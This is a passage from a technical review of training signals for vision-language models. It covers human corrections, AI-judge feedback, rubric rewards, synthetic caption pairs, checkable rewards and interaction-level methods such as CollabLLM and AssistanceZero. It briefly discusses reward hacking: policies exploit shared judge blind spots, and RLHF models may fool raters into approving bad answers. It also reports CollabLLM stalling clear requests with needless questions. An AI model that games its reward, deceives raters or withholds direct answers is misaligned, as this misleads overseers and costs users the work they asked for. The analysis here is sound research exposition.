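The models in these experiments are old, and some of the errors that people corrected in 2023 may have disappeared for other reasons. Yu and colleagues' own results suggest that better supervised training had achieved much, though not all, of what the corrections achieved. They compared their model with LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, whose developers had relied on more pre-training and better supervised data. When people checked the three models' answers to the MMHal-Bench questions, each hallucinated in 52.1 percent of answers. On a broader set of 146 prompts, which includes long descriptions, the model trained on corrections hallucinated in 55.5 percent of answers, compared with 61.0 percent for each of the others.

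Corrections may still help when the starting model is stronger. Yu and colleagues later applied their method to stronger base models and produced OmniLMM-12B. In its image descriptions, 4.5 percent of the objects mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 7.5 percent for their first model. They do not give the figure for the new base model without the corrections, so it is unclear how much human feedback contributed.

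The comparison between people and models is also dated. GPT-4o, the judge that missed the flaw in the geometry question, was released in 2024, so its failures are weak evidence about newer judges. As the answers improve, the remaining errors will probably also be harder for annotators to find, and 8 minutes may not be enough.

Human labels from these projects are still in use. *Learning What Matters* (2026) pools about 414,000 preference samples from seven datasets and records where the labels in each came from. Three have labels from AI feedback. The other four, including those of *RLHF-V* and *MM-RLHF*, consist mainly of pairs that people labelled or checked, and the paper describes them as the more faithful source. It also sorts the samples by the skill they test, so developers can see which abilities the pool covers. A consistency filter that uses several models then reduces the pool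 to about 321,000 samples.

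## The case for AI feedback and checkable rewards

One public collection of text comparisons holds about a million examples, roughly eight times as many as *MM-RLHF*. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) argue that closing this gap with new multimodal annotation would cost too much. They think the shortage holds multimodal models back, because text models have kept improving with more reinforcement learning.

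People can instead supply a small part of the training signal, such as an answer key or a set of captions, while models or fixed tests provide the rest. A model that judges less well than a careful annotator can still be more useful for training if its judgements are good enough to learn from and cheap enough to collect by the million.

### Having a model check each claim

VLFeedback, from late 2023, was an early dataset of this kind. Its developers had several vision-language models answer the same questions, and GPT-4V rated the answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. They turned the ratings into preference pairs and trained a smaller model, Silkie, on them with DPO. They called this preference distillation because the smaller model learns the larger one's preferences. A rating for a whole answer does not show which statement was wrong, a weakness Yu and colleagues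 also found in human comparisons.

In RLAIF-V, which came from much of the same team as RLHF-V, the policy generates several answers to one question, and a language model breaks each answer into separate claims. An open vision-language model then checks each claim against the image and accepts or rejects it. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the chosen one in a preference pair.

Suppose one answer reads "A red motorcycle is parked by the road. A man is sitting on it. A helmet hangs from the handlebar." The checker rejects the claims about the man and the helmet, so it counts two errors. Another answer reads "A red motorcycle is parked by the road. Nobody is on it", and has none. Checking whether a man is sitting on the motorcycle is easier than judging which of two paragraphs is better, so the checker need not be much stronger than the policy. Both answers come from the policy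 itself, so there are fewer differences in style for it to learn by mistake. But counting errors favours short answers, as MMHal-Bench also does.

RLAIF-V's pairs are now common training data, which complicates testing reward models. In VL-RewardBench, a judge has to pick the answer that people preferred in each of 1,247 pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that 326 of these pairs overlap with RLAIF-V. Reward models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80 percent of the overlapping pairs right, while models not trained on it got 60 to 64 percent. The fine-tuned models had no lead on the other pairs.

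### Judges that reason before they choose

The reward models described so far return a score. A generative reward model writes text instead. It receives the image, the question and two answers, and names the better answer. If developers already have a preference label for the pair, they can treat it as an answer key and train the judge with a checkable reward:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{accuracy}}$$

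The judge earns one point for giving its reasoning and verdict in the required format, and another if the verdict matches the label. GRPO then makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained a judge called UnifiedReward-Think in this way. They first trained an existing judge, UnifiedReward, to imitate 5,000 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning. They then had it reason about a much larger set of comparisons and trained it on the attempts that reached the right verdict. Finally, they used the comparisons it got wrong for GRPO, with eight attempts at each. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench changed as follows.

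| Training | Hallucination pairs | Average of three categories |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| + imitating GPT-4o's reasoning | 56.7% | 66.0% |
| + its own correct reasoning | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| + GRPO | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO but no written reasoning | 59.1% | 67.4% |

Imitation taught the judge the format but did not make it more accurate. Most of the later gain came on pairs that test hallucination; on pairs that test reasoning, accuracy rose only from 65.1 to 66.0 percent. The paper reports overall accuracy rising from 67.5 to 73.8 percent, but weighting its category scores by number of pairs gives a larger gain, from about 62.6 to 71.8 percent.

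The last row suggests that written reasoning matters, but the version without it also skipped the training on correct attempts, so the comparison is not quite even. Once trained, the judge averaged 71.3 percent when it gave its verdict directly, almost as high as when it wrote out its reasoning first. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from reasoning during training.

The reward checks only the verdict. With two answers to choose from, a judge that reasons badly will still pick the right one about half the time and receive the full reward. Wang, Li and colleagues reply that their judge has to score both answers on several dimensions and add up the scores, so that its verdict follows from its reasoning. The verdict is then consistent with the scores, but the scores can still be wrong.

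### Learning to judge from text first

Training a judge of this kind still requires labelled comparisons. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues took most of them from text. They trained the open model InternVL3.5-8B as a judge, first on 40,000 text comparisons with written reasons and then with reinforcement learning on 400,000 more, while keeping its image encoder frozen.

In the next stage, the judge worked on 20,000 multimodal comparisons in which GPT-5 captions replaced the images and videos. It then wrote several explanations for each comparison from the caption. The researchers kept those that agreed with the majority verdict, picked the most confident one, and trained the judge to produce the caption and the explanation from the image itself. The final stage was reinforcement learning on 20,000 comparisons with the original images and videos.

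| Judge | VL-RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Trained on the multimodal comparisons only | 66.6% |
| MSRL without the text stage | 68.8% |
| MSRL without the final image stage | 72.6% |
| Full MSRL | 75.9% |

The text stage contributed the most, which supports the idea that much of judging does not depend on the medium. It is less clear which abilities carry over. In the 8B model, accuracy rose by 18 points on general questions and by less than 4 on hallucination, but in the 4B model, it rose by 6 points on general questions and by 15 on hallucination.

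The method also still needs some multimodal labels, though fewer. Even the version without the final stage learned from labels on multimodal comparisons, because the caption stage replaced the pictures with captions but kept the labels. A specialised judge is not always the best one available. Gemini 3 Pro, with no such training, scored slightly lower than MSRL on VL-RewardBench (73.4 percent) but higher on Multimodal RewardBench (91.1 percent, against 80.5 for MSRL).

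### Writing a checklist for each question

A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, researchers at Huawei have several frontier models draft a rubric for each image and question, and then merge the drafts. Each item has a reference answer taken from the image and a weight from 1 to 3. Essential items cover what the answer must get right, while additional items cover useful facts or intermediate steps.

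A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, then gives each answer 0, ½ or 1 on every item. It does so three times, and the middle score counts. The reward is the weighted sum:

$$r(I,x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(I,x,y)$$

In a rubric for the insurance assessor's question about the motorcycle, Answer A might say that nobody is on the parked motorcycle and that the number plate is unreadable, while Answer B might describe a rider waiting on it.

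| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: nobody is on the motorcycle | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Essential: it is parked by the road | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Additional: the number plate is unreadable | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | 7 | 2 |

In a preference pair, the chosen answer must get full marks on all the essential items, except that one may get a half mark. The rejected answer must fail an essential item or get half marks on two. The researchers also required a minimum gap between the sums, set at 5 in their experiments, so A and B would just qualify.

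Unlike the corrections in *RLHF-V*, a rubric can penalise an answer for leaving out the warning about the plate, but only if the model that writes the rubric includes that warning as a criterion.

Rubrics raised the open judge's average accuracy on five sets of human preferences from 71.7 to 74.8 percent, almost level with GPT-5.4 at 74.9. Part of this accuracy comes from the frontier models that wrote the rubrics. Simply asking the judge to reason step by step lowered its average to 69.2 percent, so prompting a judge to reason does not necessarily bring the benefit that Wang, Li and colleagues found from training one to do so.

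The researchers then used rubrics to select training data. They sampled 32 answers to each question about charts, science diagrams and other problems with known answers, then selected preference pairs either by outcome or by rubric. Selecting by outcome lowered the policy's average score from 81.1 to 75.8 percent, while selecting by rubric raised it to 82.7. The researchers argue that an outcome signal misses differences in grounding and reasoning. That would explain a small gain better than a loss of five points. The experiment also covers only one model and one training recipe.

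On a wider in-house test, rubric training raised the score from 59.5 to 61.0. The paper gives more prominence to a gain of 8.65 points, but that gain is measured against the same model when it was told to be brief, which had cut its score to 52.4.

### Making the wrong answer instead of finding it

Rubrics still rely on a model to judge each answer. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* needs no judge because it makes the worse answer on purpose. The researchers take a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence" and change one word, making the fence blue. They then use the original as the chosen caption and the altered copy as the rejected one. A single processor core can make 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds.

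The reward model is equally simple. A Qwen3-VL model, whose parameters stay frozen, reads the image and the caption. At one of its intermediate layers, each token *t* of the caption has a vector $h_t$. The reward model averages these vectors and multiplies the result by a single list of trainable weights, *w*:

$$s(I,x,y) = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y} h_t$$

With the 2B model, *w* has only 2,048 numbers. Each training step applies the Bradley-Terry loss to all 64 pairings of eight original and eight altered captions. The choice of layer affects accuracy, and in the 4B model an intermediate layer was 5.8 points more accurate than the last one. The researchers did use a benchmark with human labels to choose the layer.

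Taking the rejected caption from another image taught the reward model almost nothing useful in the researchers' tests, and a simplified case shows why. Suppose each caption has a topic and is either right or wrong, and a share η of the captions on every topic are right. Captions from other images are then right as often as the originals, so accuracy does not help to tell them apart, and the reward model learns only whether the topic fits.

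Now suppose that the rejected caption is the original with its accuracy reversed. If Δ is the score of the right version minus that of the wrong one, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\eta \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-\eta)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Its derivative is σ(Δ) − η, which is zero at

$$\Delta^* = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

If 90 percent of the original captions are right, the best score gap is log 9, or about 2.2. The right version scores higher as long as more than half of the originals are right, so the method tolerates some bad captions.

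Having a model write the rejected caption is also risky. A reward model trained to prefer human captions over a model's captions of the same images scored 36 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50. It had learned to recognise human writing, which doesn't help when models wrote both answers.

With the largest backbone, 32B, the reward model scored 72.4 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8 for GPT-4o. The two scored about the same on two other benchmarks. The backbone itself is a better comparison than GPT-4o, which is dated. The researchers had the same Qwen3-VL model judge in words on only one benchmark, where it scored 64.6 percent, compared with 59.9 for the reward model built on it. Reading the score from a frozen layer takes less compute because the model generates no text, but it loses some of the model's ability to judge.

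### Equal scores, different judgements

The researchers also trained two of these reward models on separate parts of the altered captions. The first model was trained on the edits that most reduced the match between caption and image according to CLIP, the encoder used in LLaVA, and the second on edits that CLIP did not detect. On the Multimodal RewardBench categories that the researchers use for comparison, the models scored 59.7 and 60.3 percent, respectively. The second model did better on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, with 78.4 percent against 72.0, but worse on the reasoning pairs, with 56.8 percent against 63.4.

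A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would regard the two as interchangeable. The experiment is less informative about which edits are hard to see, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43 percent of all the pairs the edit came later than that. CLIP therefore often missed an edit because it was too far down the caption.

A reward model that detects planted errors may still miss natural ones. In one study, researchers had Qwen3-VL models write 16 captions per image and planted a single error in copies of some of them. Their reward models ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93 percent of the time. But when the reward models had to pick the most accurate of the 16 unaltered captions, their choices were no better than the caption Qwen3-VL would normally have given.

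The researchers therefore retrained the reward model on the policy's own errors. They checked captions with CHAIR, an automatic measure that compares the objects mentioned with a list of objects known to be in the image, and checked answers to other questions against an answer key. This gave 3,462 pairs of successes and failures. The captioning models did not change, but when the new reward model chose among 16 captions, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell 5.1 points, from about 37 to 32 percent. Always choosing the best caption would have brought it below 8 percent.

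The improved selector was a worse judge by the usual standard, as its score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9 to 61.5 percent. According to the abstract, it scored lower on every reward benchmark, but on one set of reasoning pairs its score rose slightly, from 53.3 to 53.9 percent. Because CHAIR was used for both the labels and the final measurement, the fall in hallucination covers only the objects on CHAIR's list. The captions may contain other errors or leave out more than before.

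The case for such labels is weaker when they train the policy. One round of DPO on the verified pairs cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 44.6 to 41.4 percent, but pairs with random labels cut it to 41.2 percent. The verified pairs did more to reduce the share of all mentioned objects that were absent, lowering it from 8.3 to 7.3 percent, while the random pairs lowered it only to 8.2 percent.

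### Answers that a program can check

Besides counting, a program can check other visual tasks without a learned judge. For a value read from a chart, the program can accept any answer within, say, 5 percent of the true one. If the chart shows sales of 200, any answer from 190 to 210 gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0. For a geometry problem, the program compares the final number or formula with the known solution. If the task is to mark an object in a picture, the reward can be the area of overlap between the marked box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover.

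Checkable rewards score the same answer the same way each time, however fluently it is phrased. They also allow other shortcuts. On MathVista and MMMU, two tests of mathematical and academic questions about images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that taking the most common of 16 answers beat its reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

The limits of checkable rewards come from the answer key. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks for a lucky guess, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A question can also be flawed, like the geometry problem in *MM-RLHF* that lacked a necessary length. If the key still gives a number, the program rewards the model for inventing an answer.

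Most requests for help have no answer key. The insurance assessor might ask what in the photograph she should mention in her report, and several different answers could be good. A program could check a few facts in the reply, such as the number of vehicles, but training on those checks alone would not teach a model to choose the facts that matter to her.

### Mixed rewards in released models

Developers therefore tend to divide the work between automatic checks and models that judge answers. ByteDance trained Seed1.5-VL with automatic verifiers for questions with known answers and a reward model for open-ended ones. Xiaomi's technical report on MiMo-VL (2025) describes combining checkable and preference rewards in a single stage of reinforcement learning, and notes that improving on many kinds of task at once is difficult. Alibaba's report on Qwen3-VL (2025) describes reinforcement learning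 on tasks with definite answers, such as mathematics and locating objects, and a more general stage that uses both fixed rules and a judging model.

The makers of closed models disclose less. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models but does not give their proportions.

### Blind spots that judges share

Critics reply that a judge cannot penalise an error it does not detect. If the encoder in RLAIF-V's checker loses the details of a distant clock, the checker may accept an invented time, and training then makes that invention more likely. Training also tends to steer the model towards outputs that exploit such weaknesses, which is a form of reward hacking.

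One response is to use several judges. The consistency filter in *Learning What Matters* kept a preference pair only if three models, Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.5V and InternVL3-78B, all agreed with the original label. If each judge is wrong about 10 percent of pairs and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in only one case in a thousand. If they all fail on the same pictures, all three are wrong in 10 percent of cases, and the panel is no better than one judge.

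A filter like this can remove careless labels, but it also removes any pair in which an annotator noticed something the models missed. Zhang and colleagues value those pairs most in human annotation. The same limit applies to the rubric method, where one judge scores each answer three times. Taking the median reduces the effect of random errors, but it doesn't help when the judge misreads the same detail every time.

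Altered captions avoid part of this problem because the label comes from the edit rather than from a judge's reading of the image. But the frozen model must still be able to detect the difference. If it cannot distinguish a red fence from a blue one, no choice of weights will recover the colour.

### Where people remain

People still supply much of the data. They wrote the captions used in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, even though nobody compared them. The answer keys for charts and geometry originally come from someone who knows the answer. At Huawei, the models that write rubrics are given the existing human annotations when these are trustworthy and work without them otherwise. Researchers also use benchmarks based on human preferences to test how good an automated judge is.

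In some recent methods, human labels also control when a model may learn from another model's feedback. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of Qwen3-VL together, a generator that writes answers and a critic that judges them. The training data has 39,369 comparisons labeled with human preferences. The critic first chooses between two answers and explains its choice. The generator reads the explanation and makes its own choice, and the critic may then revise its judgment.

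Each choice earns 1 point if it matches the human label and loses 1 if it does not. The critic gets an extra half point for correcting its own mistake and loses an extra point for abandoning a correct choice. The generator writes an improved version of the preferred answer only if its own choice and the critic's revised choice both match the label.

Zou and colleagues report that the generator's answers improved at all three model sizes they tried. The human label provides a check on the two models' judgements of the original pair, but not on the new answer. Only the critic judges whether the new answer is better than the one people preferred, and its judgement determines the generator's reward.

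## The case for training on whole interactions

Human comparisons, AI feedback and checkable rewards usually score one answer at a time. Supporters of training on whole interactions object that a reply can score lower than another and still lead to better work. Suppose the insurance assessor uploads a photograph of the motorcycle and asks the model to describe the damage. In one reply, the model lists every dent and scratch. In another, it points out that some of the scratches have rusted and asks whether she wants only the damage from the latest accident. A rater comparing the two replies may well choose the first because it does what she asked, but the second could stop her from reporting old damage as new.

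Admitting doubt has the same disadvantage. "I can't read the number plate" looks less helpful than an answer that gives a number, unless the rater checks the number.

In an example from *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote the code at once, assuming that the user also wanted to convert the text to lower case and remove common words. Another first asked which tool to use and how to handle errors. A language model judging the two replies for helpfulness preferred the one with immediate code. But the conversation that followed that reply ended with faulty code, while the one that began with questions ended with code that passed every test.

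### A reward for the whole trajectory

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, propose rewarding a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and of actions by the person and the AI:

$$\tau = (x_1, a_1^{H}, a_1^{AI}, x_2, a_2^{H}, a_2^{AI}, \dots, x_T, a_T^{H}, a_T^{AI})$$

Here $x_t$ is the observable situation at step *t*, $a_t^{H}$ is what the person does and $a_t^{AI}$ is what the AI does. The policy should maximize

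$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step *t*. In ordinary RLHF, the reward depends on the input and the model's answer. Here it also depends on what the person does, such as checking a description, editing it or copying it straight into a report.

The policy controls only the AI's actions, but these influence what the person does next. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues describe a developer who relies on an assistant's code at first, checks it more carefully after some errors, and relaxes again once the assistant proves reliable. A wrong line of code does little harm while the developer is checking everything, but more once they have relaxed. The developer may also gladly accept code that later proves hard to maintain. A reward for a single answer would count the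 acceptance as a success, but a reward for the whole trajectory could include the later trouble.

This position paper reports no experiments and leaves open how to measure *r*\* in real work. It draws on a workshop with 70 participants, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences.

### Complementarity in numbers

The same notation gives a formal definition of complementarity. The joint reward must be higher than the reward that either party would get while the other does nothing (∅):

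$$r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t}) > \max\big(r^*(x_t, a_t^{H}, \varnothing; \tau_{<t}),\; r^*(x_t, \varnothing, a_t^{AI}; \tau_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose a person reads 80 of 100 charts correctly, a model reads 88, and the two together read 85. The model's help lets the person read five more charts correctly, but the pair does not achieve complementarity because the model alone reads 88. Anyone who cared only about the number of correct charts would let the model work alone.

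The pair's possible score depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose they are both wrong on four charts:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

If the pair gets the 72 easy charts right and the four hard ones wrong, its score depends on the 24 charts where only one of them is right. A score of 85 means they got 13 of these right, hardly better than tossing a coin. They would get 16 right by always following the model. They need at least 17 to beat the model, and could reach a total of 96 by getting all 24 right.

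The model can help with this without reading any more charts correctly. Suppose it expresses doubt on eight of the 24 charts, and the person is right on six of those eight. If she trusts her own reading on those eight and the model's on the other 16, she gets six of the eight right and 14 of the 16. The pair's score rises to 92, while the model's own score stays at 88. Training that favours confident answers could remove these expressions of doubt.

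Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues state the inequality for a single step, but a clarifying question may produce nothing of value in the step where the model asks it. It makes more sense to compare total rewards at the end of the work. Maximizing the joint reward also does not guarantee complementarity. If a new model reads 95 charts correctly alone and the pair's score rises from 85 to 92, the pair has improved but still reads three fewer charts correctly than the model alone.

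Other comparisons matter besides the one with the better party. If the rules require the assessor to read the charts and sign the report herself, 85 is an improvement on 80.

### Scoring a reply by simulating what follows

Developers need something measurable in place of *r*\*. CollabLLM, which works with text only, scores a reply by simulating the conversation that might follow. Let *h* be the conversation so far, *m* the model's reply, *f* a possible continuation and *g* the user's goal. The multiturn-aware reward is

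$$\text{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(f \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

In words, it is the average score of the conversations that could follow this reply. A language model simulates the user. It is given the goal, imitates the style of the user's earlier messages and adds typical user behaviour. To save computing time, the simulation covers only the next few turns.

The score of a conversation combines the quality of the work with the user's experience:

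$$R^* \approx S(\text{final work}, y_g) - \min(\lambda N, 1) + R_{\text{LLM}}$$

*S* compares the final work with a reference solution $y_g$. *N* is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and λ is the penalty for each token, capped at one point in total. $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement.

Suppose the assessor wants help with a letter about the motorcycle claim, and the model can either draft it immediately or first ask who will read it. Two simulated conversations follow each reply:

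| First reply | Work | Length penalty | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, first simulation | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Draft, second simulation | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Question, first simulation | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Question, second simulation | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The draft averages 0.5 and the question averages 1.1, so the question becomes the chosen reply in a preference pair. Wu and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open text model, on such pairs with DPO and on the rewards with PPO.

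In their document task, GPT-4o-mini simulates a user who wants an article and works from a summary of one published on the website Medium. BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording, then compares the finished document with the original. Another model rates how interactive the assistant was.

| Assistant | BLEU | Tokens per conversation | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.2 | 2,490 | 46 |
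| The same, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 2,180 | 62 |
| CollabLLM with PPO | 38.5 | 2,000 | 78 |
| CollabLLM with online DPO | 36.8 | 2,000 | 92 |

A simple instruction to ask questions accounts for 2.8 of the 4.6 points that the DPO version gained in BLEU. BLEU is a crude measure here, because a good article in different words would score badly. The abstract's figure of 18.5 percent better task performance is an average of relative gains over the prompted model: 5 percent on documents, 18 percent on code and 32 percent on mathematics. In mathematics, the share of problems solved rose from 12.5 to 16.5 percent.

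The more important test is whether looking ahead helps. Wu and colleagues trained one version on the same mixture of task score, length and engagement, but measured them immediately after the reply. It did worse than the versions trained on simulated continuations, so the benefit does not come only from choosing better measures.

The training also made the model ask for clarification more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 percent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15 percent for GPT-4o. But it failed to answer directly on 28 percent of the clear ones, compared with 4 percent for GPT-4o.

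### What people thought of CollabLLM

The study with real users had 201 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each chose a topic for a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and worked on the document with one of three assistants: the base model, the base model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Participants did not know which assistant they had. They exchanged at least eight messages with it and then rated the document and the experience from 1 to 10.

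CollabLLM's documents received an average rating of 8.5, and about 57 percent of its users gave their document at least a 9, compared with 39 percent of base model users. Participants were 17.6 percent more satisfied with CollabLLM than with the base model and spent 10.4 percent less time. The prompted model was the slowest of the three, and one of its users complained that it kept asking the same questions. One CollabLLM user praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", but another had to repeat information.

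These results show that people liked working with the model. But participants rated their own documents, and pride in a longer discussion may have raised the ratings. Participants also wrote every document with an assistant, so the study can compare assistants but not test for complementarity.

### Human preferences in conversations with images

*InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgements of conversations in which the user and the model can both use text and images. A user might upload a picture of a cake, ask for a better design, ask to see it with frosting, and then ask for a change to the result. The dataset has 15,604 opening questions, about 52,600 conversations with an average of 5.3 images each, and 32,459 human preference annotations. About 42 percent of the conversations have five or more turns.

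Models wrote the conversations. Several models took turns to answer and to ask follow-up questions, with tools for generating, editing and finding images. At each turn, the researchers kept a few questions and a few answers to each, so the conversations branch like a tree. Annotators then scored and compared the branches, first turn by turn and then as whole conversations, on nine dimensions:

| Each turn | Whole conversation |
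|---|---|
| Match between text and image | Awareness of context |
| Visual quality | Helpfulness and completeness |
| Coherence with earlier turns | Recognition of crucial steps |
| Text quality | Match between text and images |
| | Consistency of style |

The dimensions for whole conversations cover faults that are invisible in a single answer. For example, a model teaching someone to draw a cat should not suggest colouring it before the outline exists, and a model revising a design should not repeat a suggestion the user has already rejected. The turn-level dimensions do not measure whether a reply improved later ones, so a useful question gets no particular credit.

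Chen, Hong and colleagues tested how well general models could predict the human labels. When GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini chose between two turns or two conversations, they agreed with the human label in 50 to 55 percent of cases on average, where guessing would give 50. A judge trained on the dataset reached 75 percent. Two people agreed with each other in 81 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the dimension. The general models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the result suggests AI feedback was a poor substitute for people on this kind of material.

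Judge models learned human preferences better from labels on individual turns than from labels on whole conversations, which complicates the case for training on whole interactions. A judge trained on the early turns could also predict preferences in later ones, but less well as the conversation went on.

InterMT comes closest to multimodal collaboration among these projects, but its annotators judged conversations they hadn't taken part in. Their labels show which conversation looked better to an observer, and a user with a job to finish might have chosen differently.

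### Remembering how a person likes to work

A person who uses the same assistant for weeks should not have to explain their habits every time. *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant learns these habits. The benchmark is text only. It has 100 simulated users, each with a persona and three preferences about how to work, such as short answers with the key points at the end. Each user brings the assistant 20 problems in mathematics, logic, medicine or general knowledge, one per session.

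The simulated user keeps a draft answer that the assistant cannot see. The user updates the draft only when a reply is helpful and in line with their preferences. Otherwise, they tell the assistant what they prefer. The benchmark records how often the final draft is right, how often the user has to correct how the assistant behaves, and how long the conversation lasts.

After each session, the assistant writes notes about the user and reads them before the next one. With these notes, Llama-3.3-70B raised its users' success rate from 41.8 to 46.4 percent, and corrections fell from 3.0 to 2.0 per session. Part of this rise in success follows from the rules of the simulation, in which users refuse to learn from badly presented help and so learn more when the presentation improves. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people can often use badly presented help anyway.

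They also used GRPO to improve the notes. Another model rewarded notes that covered every preference the user had expressed, without inventing any. Without this training, memory slightly lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's success rate, from 36.2 to 35.2 percent, but with it memory raised the rate to 39.6 percent. The reward applies to the notes, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the replies were trained on the outcome of later sessions.

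Nineteen people then worked through three sessions with the memory and three without it. In the third session on coding problems, the median conversation took 6 turns with the memory and 10 without. But the participants were following preferences set for the study, and they found the memory less helpful when the sessions covered different kinds of work.

### Assistance games

CollabLLM gives the user's goal to the simulator and the scoring function, and training favours replies that tend to serve such goals. An assistance game makes the AI's uncertainty about the goal part of the problem. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

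A person H and an assistant R act in the same environment and share one reward. It depends on parameters θ, which describe the goal and which only the person knows. At each step the environment is in a state $s_t$, both parties act, and both receive the same reward. The policies $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ should maximize

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t^{H}, a_t^{R}; \theta)\Big]$$

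where γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The person's policy may depend on θ. The assistant's can depend only on the history of states and actions, so it has to work out the goal from what the person does.

Suppose the assessor wants either a report on damage or a report on liability, and the assistant gives the first a probability *p* of at least one half. Starting on the right report is worth 1 and starting on the wrong one is worth −1, so starting on the damage report immediately is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. At *p* = 0.6, that is only 0.2. If asking settles the matter but takes time worth 0.1 to her, it is worth 0.9. The assistant should therefore ask when *p* is below 0.95 and start work when *p* is higher.

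Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive for deception found in RLHF. In RLHF, a model can earn reward by fooling a rater into approving a bad answer, but in an assistance game the reward depends on whether the work serves the person's actual goal. The argument holds only if the training uses that goal, so in practice somebody still has to supply the goals or a way to measure success.

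Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the person's behaviour is fixed, finding the best assistant reduces to solving a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard problem of acting with incomplete information. These problems are hard to solve, and earlier work on assistance games mostly considered about ten possible goals or fewer.

### AssistanceZero in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues tried the approach on a much larger problem. In their version of the building game Minecraft, the person knows which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to build, and the assistant does not. Each block that brings the building closer to the goal adds one point, and each mistake subtracts one. The assistant works from the grid of blocks and the players' actions, without text or images.

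PPO failed at this. If the assistant is 60 percent sure that a block is correct, placing it gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average but loses a point four times in ten. The person's action changes the shared reward in the same step, so the assistant can also lose a point for something the person did. Early in training, the assistant learned most clearly that placing blocks tends to be a mistake, so it learned to build almost nothing.

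AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts rewards and the person's next actions, and the search uses these predictions to compare plans. Its developers tested it with a simulated builder that imitates human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
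|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with further improvements | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The pair completed more of the house, and the builder did about a fifth less work. This very probably meets the formal definition of complementarity, because an assistant with nobody to watch would have no information about which house to build. But in this game the person always knows something essential, which is not always true of someone reading charts alongside a more accurate model.

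Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant than without it. When one player broke a block because the walls were too high, the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer. Players rated the assistant almost as helpful as an expert human, and much more helpful than an assistant that had gone through the equivalent of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. That comparison leaves out RLHF, which usually follows those two stages in training language models and which Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace. The result is evidence that assistance games work better than imitation, but it does not show that they work better than preference training.

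### Simulated users and real ones

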